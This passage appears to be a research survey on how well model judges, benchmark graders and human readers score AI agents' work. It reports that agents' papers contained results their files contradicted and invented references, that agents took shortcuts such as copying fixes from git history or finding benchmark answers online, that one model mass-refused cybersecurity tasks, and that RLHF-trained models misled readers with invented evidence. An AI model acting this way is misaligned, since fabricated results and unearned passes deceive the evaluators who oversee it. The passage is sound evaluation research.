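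Two members of the team then examined each paper along with its code, logs and result files. They focused on faults that anyone can verify, such as a reported number that doesn't match the result file or a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

| Agent | Average score from the model reviewer | Papers whose results didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
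| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

The model reviewer gave human papers an average score of 5.34 if ICLR had rejected them and 5.59 if it had accepted them. By these scores, Claude Code's papers were at the level of a typical submission, but almost a third of them reported results that its own files contradicted. Codex scored half a point lower and had far fewer such faults. Many of its experiments were too small to support a conclusion, so having fewer faults doesn't make it the better researcher. Still, the model reviewer's ranking did not reflect a difference in honesty that most readers would consider decisive.

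The model reviewer never saw the files, so it couldn't have checked the results against them. A human conference reviewer usually reads only the manuscript too, and might well have missed the same faults. In this respect, the audit reflects a difference in available evidence more than a difference between a model and people.

Zhang and colleagues also had the three agents review every paper with access to the files. Claude Code's average score was 0.85 lower than the manuscript-only reviewer had given it, and Codex's was 0.42 lower, which reduced Claude Code's lead from half a point to a tenth of a point. The instructions and the reviewing models also changed, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. Still, evaluators whose judges see only a finished report could easily try giving them the files too.

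Even on manuscripts alone, the Stanford reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differ by only 0.25 points. Given how widely scores vary within each group, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues read its reviews of these papers and classified each as favouring acceptance or rejection. The reviews favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If the conference's decisions were correct, the reviewer's false-pass rate is 52% and its false-fail rate is 24%. At those rates, the formula given earlier would shrink a true difference of 30 points between two systems to about 7.

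The conference's decisions are an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues also report that the human reviewers' scores separated accepted from rejected papers by 1.52 points, six times the gap in the model's scores. This comparison is unfair to the model because ICLR used those human scores when deciding which papers to accept.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 agent-written papers would meet the standard of a top conference. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their counts of mismatched results. They inspected the papers themselves, knew that agents had written them, and could see the automatic reviews. Preconceptions could easily affect their judgment of a paper's overall merit, but are less likely to affect their judgment of whether two numbers match.

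### Research judged by people who had answered the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper, who had unusual expertise in its question, then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

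Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly chosen data, conclusions that the experiments didn't support and writing that was hard to follow. They also praised some parts, including the literature review and the initial hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

The agents had also collected automatic reviews as they worked. One reviewer was a separate model instance that was given only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. It mostly gave "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than either expert's, and never recommended acceptance. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the system Zhang and colleagues used, recommended accepting early drafts, while two other outside tools were much less favourable. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports. People who can choose among several judges may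 be tempted to do the same.

The automatic reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms. Viet Nguyen, the expert on the tabular-data paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that none could work. The agent's own reviewer had made nearly the same point, that six hand-designed statistics don't establish a general negative result. The main problem with the automatic reviews was that they listed fatal objections alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. An evaluator who looks only for missing criticisms would overlook the poor prioritization and rate these reviews highly.

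Agents that revised their papers for the automatic reviewer still didn't get its approval. One went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "Weak Reject" every time. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the judges graded a model's answers much more leniently as training progressed. An obvious difference is that Zhou's training changed the model itself, while these agents only edited a paper.

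None of this establishes how accurate the automatic reviewers were. Both papers were bad, and as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right. Testing the reviewers' accuracy would require some good papers as well. The experts also knew that an agent had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way, which might have made them less receptive. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and materials from the runs for others to check, except for the agent's paper and detailed logs for the study that was still unpublished.

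### Good work that a grader rejected

The audits so far mostly looked for bad work with a good score. Good work with a bad score is easier to overlook, because people seldom read outputs that have already failed.

When a model screens work for human experts, its wrong rejections can go unnoticed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to work through 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Automatic checking filtered the results, and mathematicians then assessed what remained for correctness and novelty. The project addressed 13 of the problems, five of them with apparently new solutions. The mathematicians could catch wrong proofs that the model had passed, but they couldn't recover correct ones it had discarded, so 13 may be an undercount.

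In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which AI agents operate websites or desktop software. Most of these benchmarks grade with a script, which might check whether the final answer contains a certain string or a file has the right contents.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | In fact successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
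|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 outputs scored as failures, 16 were successes (10.7%, 95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%). In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book, but the grader marked the answer as a failure. On OSWorld, the scripts missed valid solutions that their writers hadn't anticipated. In the seven broken tasks, success was impossible or something outside the agent's control prevented it. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

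Two language models labelled all 150 attempts in this sample, but the two groups of people who then checked it labelled only 104, including every attempt on which the models had disagreed. For the other 46, Dong and colleagues used the label the models agreed on. If both models missed the same unconventional success among those 46, nobody would have caught it. The sample for each benchmark is also small, so WorkArena's zero out of 24 doesn't show that its scripts never reject good work.

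The 10.7% is the share of failures that were really successes, not the false-fail rate. To calculate the false-fail rate, one also has to know how many good outputs passed, and Dong and colleagues read none of the passes. Suppose a system scores 40% and the same 10.7% applies to its failures. Then about 6 of every 100 attempts are successes that the grader missed. The rest depends on the passes:

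| If this share of the passes is genuine | True success rate | False-fail rate | The score of 40% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 14% | 6 points too low |
| Half | 26% | 24% | 14 points too high |

The second row is plausible, since METR's maintainers rejected more than half of the code changes that had passed their tests. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't reveal false passes. A benchmark developer who corrected only the false failures they found would raise every system's score, making the scores less accurate if false passes were more common.

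The auditors also identified fewer attempts wrongly marked as failures when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the records. GPT-5.5's count fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6. With only the agent's written reasoning and list of actions, both models missed evidence that the task had been done.

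## Case reports: errors found by reading transcripts

People who read the transcript behind a surprising score sometimes find that the test was at fault. They usually report these errors one at a time, often with the score before and after the test was fixed. In some cases the grader failed good work, in others it passed work that the agent hadn't really done, and in a few the grader never ran or the log was wrong.

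### Good work marked as a failure

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In late 2025 the benchmark's team scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on the hard version, below the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then looked into the result, and the team checked what he found. Anthropic says the score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive setup. The team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the effects of these two changes. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

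| Scaffold and marking | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic marking | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code, automatic marking | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, eight tasks re-marked by hand and one removed | 42 of 44 | 95% |

(Thirty-five passes plus eight make 43, so one of the nine affected tasks must already have counted as a pass.)

A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Changing the scaffold accounts for about two thirds of the rise, so much of the original shortfall was real and came from a poor combination of model and scaffold. Claude Code isn't the better scaffold for every model, since Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it.

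The other third came from grading faults. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. The interval's width depends on how much the results vary, so when the code produced the same number every time, the interval shrank to a single point and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 when the reference value began 96.124991. Other tasks were worded so loosely that the grader marked answers based on a valid reading of the question as wrong.

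These faults had been there from the start, but they were hard to notice when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored only about 20% and most of their failures were fair. When an agent later reached 78%, faults in the benchmark caused eight of its ten failures. The team re-marked only this run. All other entries on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, have only automatic scores, so it would be unfair to compare the re-marked score of 95% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62%.

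METR found a different fault in the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The instructions for some tasks were to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher score. According to Anthropic, this meant that models that followed the instructions, such as Claude, scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal. Anthropic gives no scores from before and after the repair. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists in a table what may be the same fault, a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

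It isn't always clear whether a failure was unfair. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the customer than the expected one. The airline might disagree, and reading the transcript can't determine whether the task should be graded from the customer's point of view or the airline's.

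Kirgis and colleagues found many more faults in an earlier benchmark, τ-bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving a simulated airline customer. They tested 13 models and looked for tasks that almost none of them solved, especially those where the more capable models did worse. They used two language models to assess from the transcripts whether the grader should have accepted the result, and then people checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

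Without the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that a model got right five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% on average. The average on the 25 removed tasks must therefore have been only about 1.6%, and removing the half of a test that almost no model passes will roughly double any score. The 40% figure is better if all 25 tasks were faulty, but too high if some were just hard. Kirgis and colleagues learned afterwards that another group had reported many of the same faults in 2025, which gives the diagnosis some independent support.

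### Failures in which the agent never tried

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a review of 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tests. Nine anonymous models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. To pass a task, the agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so reading them all was not feasible.

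The reviewers began by reading a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noting anything odd. They then turned their observations into counts across the whole set, such as the number of messages in each transcript and how often the agent called each tool. For a small subset, they also had GPT-4.1 check every message for particular statements, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved.

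About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were refusals to help. It typically entered the refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader correctly recorded that the model hadn't found the flag, but these attempts contained almost no evidence of what the model was capable of, which is what AISI wanted to know.

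How much the refusals lowered the model's score depends on how they were spread over the tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If a model solves a task 30% of the time when it tries, ten attempts without refusals have a 97% chance of including a success. If the model refuses at random in 30% of attempts, the chance is still about 90%. But if it refuses all ten attempts at a task, that task counts as unsolved even if the model could have solved it. AISI thinks the model might have scored much higher without the refusals, but it didn't publish a corrected score.

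Several other models gave up after an initial attempt and stopped using their tools. One began its resignation with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Some of these models might have solved more tasks with different prompts, though AISI didn't test this either.

AISI acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for choosing transcripts or taking notes in the manual stage, so its reading can't show how common most of these oddities were. The long runs of refusals are an exception, because the message counts covered every transcript.

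### Passes the agent hadn't earned

Readers of transcripts also find agents that passed by taking a shortcut, which the output alone may not show. For example, Wahi's contract-review agents copied the expected answers.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes an example from SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the git history, which records past changes to a software project, and found the developers' own fix for the problem. It then made the identical change, including the explanatory comment. A maintainer would have good reason to accept this code, but it isn't evidence that the model could have fixed the problem itself. Anthropic found that Claude had gained a similar advantage in some internal tests by looking at git history left over from earlier attempts.

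Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), from the group behind CORE-Bench, found shortcuts in a much larger set of runs for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000, and used language models to help read the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, and found the answers. On τ-bench, a scaffold gave the agent worked examples that included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they withdrew the results.

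Reports of unearned passes seldom include a corrected score. Unfair failures are easier to correct, because someone can re-mark the answer. For an unearned pass, evaluators usually have to block the shortcut and run the agent again, since the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore calculate how much a shortcut inflated a score only where they have a comparable score without the shortcut.

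CORE-Bench's 95% may include some unearned passes as well. On the easy and medium versions, Mohl and colleagues found that the agent could often read the answer in the code that draws a chart. In one task, the agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in a plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the last script without running any of the scripts. In other tasks, models guessed answers that are common in scientific papers, such as a p-value of "<0.05". The hard version also gives the agent the paper's code, so similar shortcuts may work there. The benchmark's team re-marked answers that the grader had rejected but doesn't report a similar check of the passes.

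### Graders that didn't run and logs that were wrong

In some cases the grading rule was sound but the surrounding software didn't apply it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found four such faults on two public leaderboards by recomputing published figures from the saved logs.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench Airline with two scaffolds, one built for the benchmark and one general-purpose. The general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks where the expected solution reads or changes the database. HAL had recorded many of that scaffold's attempts as failures without grading them, so the gap may not show that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised tasks. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer over to a human or because the simulated customer sends a closing signal.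 The general-purpose scaffold often sent a last message and exited before either happened. The grader ran on only 51% of its attempts, compared with 98% for the other scaffold.

Liu replayed the agents' actions from the logs and applied the benchmark's rule to the missing attempts. The general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the average gap between the two scaffolds disappeared. The general-purpose scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight.

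Most of the rise came from tasks in which the agent shouldn't change anything. The grader passes these tasks whenever the database ends unchanged, even if the agent didn't help the customer. On tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The new comparison is fairer because the same rule now applies to both scaffolds, but 43% may still overstate how well the agents served their customers.

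HAL's saved records had another fault. The grader carries out the expected actions itself to work out the correct final state of the database, and the software had added these to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence, so even a careful reader would have credited the agent with perfect work. The grader's actions are difficult to separate from the agent's, and Liu's first audit missed 73 attempts in which they were in the middle of the list instead of at the end.

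The third HAL fault inflated reported costs. The software counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs. One run that cost $74.99 appears on the leaderboard at $149.98. Because the error affected only some runs, it also distorted comparisons of the agents' value for money.

Regrading old transcripts can introduce new errors. τ²-bench's maintainers provide a program that applies the latest grader to saved transcripts. It failed to recognise four files of one type and rebuilt their test environment without the tools the simulated customer had used. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings about individual tool calls but still printed a score.

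HAL's maintainers reproduced its three faults on their own archive and added notes to the leaderboard in October 2026, but by early November they had not changed the archived numbers. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that the grader marked. A figure of 51% beside the general-purpose scaffold's score would have exposed the first fault without anyone reading a transcript.

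### Using models to read transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching thousands of transcripts at once. It runs *scanners*, functions that each look for something specific, such as a refusal or an attempt to use an unavailable tool. In the procedure from AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, people first read some transcripts to learn what to look for. After the scanner's first run, they check a sample of its results against a correct answer or human labels.

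Having a model scan transcripts is cheap compared with having people read them. In its cybersecurity review, AISI paid about £30 per question to have a model check 90 failed attempts. At that rate, having the model answer one question about all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100.

Mohl and colleagues measured how accurate such scanners are. They wrote scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault and ran each with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five people graded transcripts for the same faults on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant a clear fault. They made 770 gradings during the scanners' development and 742 to test the finished versions. The table gives the test results, corrected for people having read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others.

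| Fault | Human gradings | Faults GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4's flags that were right | Faults Sonnet 4.6 found | Sonnet 4.6's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 333 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 79 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Many false alarms occurred because the scanners didn't account for the benchmark's purpose. GPT-5.4 often flagged missing software in CORE-Bench, although installing the software is part of the task. The scanners also flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench for giving the agent access to secret information, although CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites.

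The scanners may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because the people who graded the test set could see the scanners' results, which may have influenced them. Those who graded the development set couldn't. Agreement between scanner and people (weighted kappa) was higher on the test set in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault. For GPT-5.4 and unclear answer formats, it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. A rise is surprising because tools usually do better on the data used to develop them. But the two sets drew on different benchmarks, which could explain some or all of it.

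If a language model is used to find a grader's mistakes, someone has to check that model too, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be good enough to find that behaviour. Mohl's results support this only in part, since the same model found 93% of one kind of fault and 25% of another.

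I find another reply more convincing, which is that a person can read the passage a scanner flags before accepting the flag. Five out of six flags from GPT-5.4's scanner for broken tools were wrong, so it can't be trusted to judge transcripts alone, but it can still save people a lot of reading. The published rates imply that it flagged about 115 of 895 transcripts and that about 18 of those contained a real fault, out of about 25 in the whole set. To find 18 by reading transcripts at random, people would have to read about 650. These numbers are rough, because the reviewers confirmed only ten such faults in their sample.

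This works for the faults that a scanner flags but not for those it misses. Sonnet 4.6's scanner for broken tools missed more than four fifths of them, so finding no flags would have been little reassurance. To learn what a scanner misses, people also need to read some unflagged transcripts, as Mohl's reviewers did. Scanners also depend on the log, just as people do, so a scanner run on HAL's saved records would have treated the grader's actions as the agent's.

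### Which errors get reported

Case reports show that an error can happen, but they can't show how often, because people rarely publish transcripts in which they found nothing wrong. The audits discussed earlier allowed estimates of error rates because their counts included every output examined.

The mix of errors in these reports also depends on where people looked. Carlini investigated a low score for his own employer's newest model, and developers have an obvious reason to look for unfair failures in their own models' results. Kirgis and colleagues concentrated on tasks that almost no model solved, and AISI's reviewers began with failed attempts. These choices all make reviewers more likely to find unfair failures than unearned passes. Anthropic's report about git history is an exception, because it concerned an advantage for its own model.

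Liu expects other leaderboards to have many undiscovered faults. Liu argues that their software is built in similar ways, and that a few days' work on two leaderboards was enough to find four faults. This is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to estimate a rate.

Some evaluators have counted the faulty tasks in a whole benchmark, which comes closer. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of 50 tasks, and the CORE-Bench team found them in 9 of 45. When METR (2026) revised its set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. All three counts are of tasks rather than scores, and a faulty task can still give the right result. For example, an agent that is far from solving a task will fail even if the grader rounds incorrectly.

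## How reliable the human readers are

Audits and case reports use a person's reading of an output to correct a grader's score. This helps only if the reading is more accurate than the score. Readers disagree with each other, change their criteria as they go, miss errors, and sometimes find wrong answers convincing. These problems need separate measurements, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

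### Disagreement between experts

For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional questions, two experts judged whether answers to 101 tasks met each rubric criterion. Their agreement was only 0.59 (kappa), even though the criteria were written out for them.

Readers agree less when they have to find the errors themselves. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On one set, their totals were similar, at 176 and 154, but the overlap between their marks was only 0.34 on the more generous of two measures, where 1 means identical marks.

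High agreement between readers can also be weak evidence that they are reliable. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators rated a model's summaries of court judgments from 1 to 5. They gave exactly the same rating 64% to 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, and were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time. But most items got the same high rating. Two careless readers who gave everything a 4 or a 5 would also have stayed within a point, so the figures don't show that these annotators would have recognised bad work.

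Disagreement between readers limits how closely a judge can match any one of them. Suppose two readers each give the right pass/fail verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs. A judge that is equally accurate, and whose mistakes are also independent, agrees with each reader on 82% too, so it is unreasonable to expect closer agreement from it. Even a judge that is always right agrees with each reader on only 90%, because the reader is wrong about the rest. A judge could exceed 90% only by repeating some of the reader's mistakes.

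A judge's kappa with a human reader means little without the kappa between human readers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users contradict them, reports a kappa of only 0.52 between a judge and an expert on what became of the model's original claim. A second expert, who saw neither set of labels, reached 0.54 with the first, so the categories were evidently hard for people to apply too.

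Sometimes a model judge agrees with the human readers more than they agree with each other. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1, the judge, rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. The students gave the same rating 56% of the time, while the judge matched one student on 80% and the other on 62%. The judge could be more accurate than either student, or it could simply apply the scale the way one of them does. Only a standard independent of all three could show which explanation is right.

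### Criteria that change during the reading

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine experienced developers use a tool for writing automatic checks of a model's outputs. The model had picked out the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets. The developers marked some of its outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected checks that agreed with their marks.

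Most of the developers changed their criteria while marking, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they met an unexpected kind of fault, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two developers began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing the model's outputs. One developer twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

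Marking also exposed disagreements that the wording of a criterion had hidden. The developers all wanted output without hashtags. One meant that the model should leave out Nike altogether if the tweet said "#Nike", while another only wanted the symbol removed. The tool gave both developers the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the second.

A rubric written before anyone has read the outputs will probably lack some criteria that its author would later want. But if readers revise it halfway through, their early and late marks no longer measure the same thing. A sensible compromise is to mark a first batch, revise the rubric, and then use the final version to re-mark that batch and mark the rest.

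When a reader's standard drifts from "all" to "most", the change may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may mean that the reader has got used to the model's failings. If a team lets its standard change with each new system, it can't compare the systems' scores, so it needs to mark both systems in a comparison under the same final rubric.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to the standards that courts apply to new cases. Their evidence is thin, because the sessions lasted about an hour and nearly everyone worked on the same supplied task. The study shows that criteria drift, but it can't show how long the drift would continue with more reading.

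### Errors that readers miss

The time a reader needs depends on the task. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each worked about six hours for $75 and produced 10,800 labels in total, or about six seconds and two cents per label. They agreed closely, but they only had to compare a model's answer with the correct one, and nobody could check the due diligence memo that quickly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set a harder task. Readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose the right one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Before the model received the training that the study tested, readers accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers. People can do the task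 with enough time, since groups of three to five readers produced the benchmark's answer key without a time limit.

Other readers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation with the truth would have been about √0.63, or 0.79. They must often have made the same mistakes, probably because they relied on the same kind of check. In a pilot, readers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34. Agreement between readers can therefore overstate their accuracy, as can agreement within a panel of judges.

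Expertise matters too, though not for every quality. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), laypeople and clinically trained experts rated models' replies to people seeking emotional support. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothes the user and 0.69 on how far it helps the user see the problem differently. The laypeople's average rating agreed with the experts' average at only 0.53 and 0.51. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so the laypeople were probably judging something different from what the experts judged. On how far a reply endorses the user's view, kappa was 0.41 between laypeople and experts and 0.40 between the experts themselves, so training made little visible difference.

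When Cong and colleagues left out the crowd workers' ratings of summaries, the larger judge models agreed with people much more, which also shows the effect of expertise. None of these studies measured fatigue, and a reader's accuracy in the first twenty minutes may be a poor predictor of their accuracy in the fifth hour.

### Readers persuaded by wrong answers

Many developers train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly or that a reward model predicts they would rate highly. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, and 45 readers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

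| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | All verdicts mistaken, before | All verdicts mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests as reward | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Readers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the top row, readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on each question and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reader tried.

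Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be misled in the same way. They also present the effect as a result of ordinary training, but a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on that. It reports that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, and that the model in training received so little of it that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of questions unanswerable. With so little of the passage, the model could not learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

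Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't improve at its expense. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

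In a reply in the critique's LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source either. That fairly describes many hurried readers, but a developer who wants accurate answers would normally avoid this set-up.

The dispute is about how often training produces persuasive wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism leaves its measurements largely intact. Readers who had the passage and three minutes accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, which matters more to anyone planning a spot check than the dispute does.

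*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results measure the language of the answers, not how many false ones readers believed, so they don't show how large the effect on readers is.

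### Whether strong judges now beat human readers

Some researchers conclude that a good judge can replace human raters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports that its judges "can reliably substitute for human annotation" in two comparative tasks. Three graduate students rated 50 items for each task. The test leaves out one student at a time and compares how well the judge and that student agree with the other two. In one task, the judge did at least as well as the student in 89% of comparisons, and the student did at least as well as the judge in 81%. In the other task, the figures were 90% and 89%.

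This is good evidence that replacing one of these students with the judge would have changed little. The other students' ratings served as the truth, so the result isn't evidence that the judge was right more often. A cheap judge can also pass the test while being somewhat worse than a person, here by up to 0.15.

GPT-4.1 seems to agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. On PRBench, its average kappa with the two experts was 0.605, compared with 0.589 between the experts. On macro F1, the measure used for HealthBench, the experts were slightly ahead, at 0.813 to 0.802. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on both measures.

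*CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers long answers to clinical questions, found that GPT-4o agreed with experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and sometimes better. It still recommends using model judges to supplement experts when they are scarce, not to replace them. It compares GPT-4o with the experts' average rating, which is easier to match than a single expert's.

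*What Users Cannot See* also compares its judges with an average of two experts and warns against concluding that the judges beat the experts. The reasoning used earlier for the fourth rater gives a rough correction. If the kappa between two experts behaves like a correlation r, a third expert of the same quality should correlate with their average at √2 × r / √(1 + r).

| Quality of the reply | Laypeople's average | Two model judges | Expected for a third expert |
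|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes the user | 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Helps the user see the problem differently | 0.51 | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Endorses the user's view | 0.41 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 0.48 |

The judges came closer to the experts than laypeople did on all three qualities. They probably fell short of a third expert on the top two. Their lead over a third expert on the last may be due to chance, because the experts' own kappa there could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. If it were 0.64, a third expert would reach 0.71.

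The claim therefore holds best when the alternative is a lay rater and the aim is to predict what experts would say. All four of these studies use other people's ratings as the standard, so they can't detect errors those people shared. Where an answer can be checked, a judge may well do better than a hurried person. When Zhou's judge had to solve each mathematics problem itself, it passed only about 1% of the wrong answers. But the judge of the Polish law exam gave nearly full marks for legal provisions to texts citing nonexistent articles. A fair test would give current judges and well-paid, unhurried readers the same outputs and check both against an independently established truth.

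### Protocols for careful reading

The easiest precaution is to hide the judge's score from the human readers. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human raters saw neither the judge's labels nor each other's. Readers then lose any useful pointers in the judge's comments, but they can read those after recording their own verdict and note any change separately.

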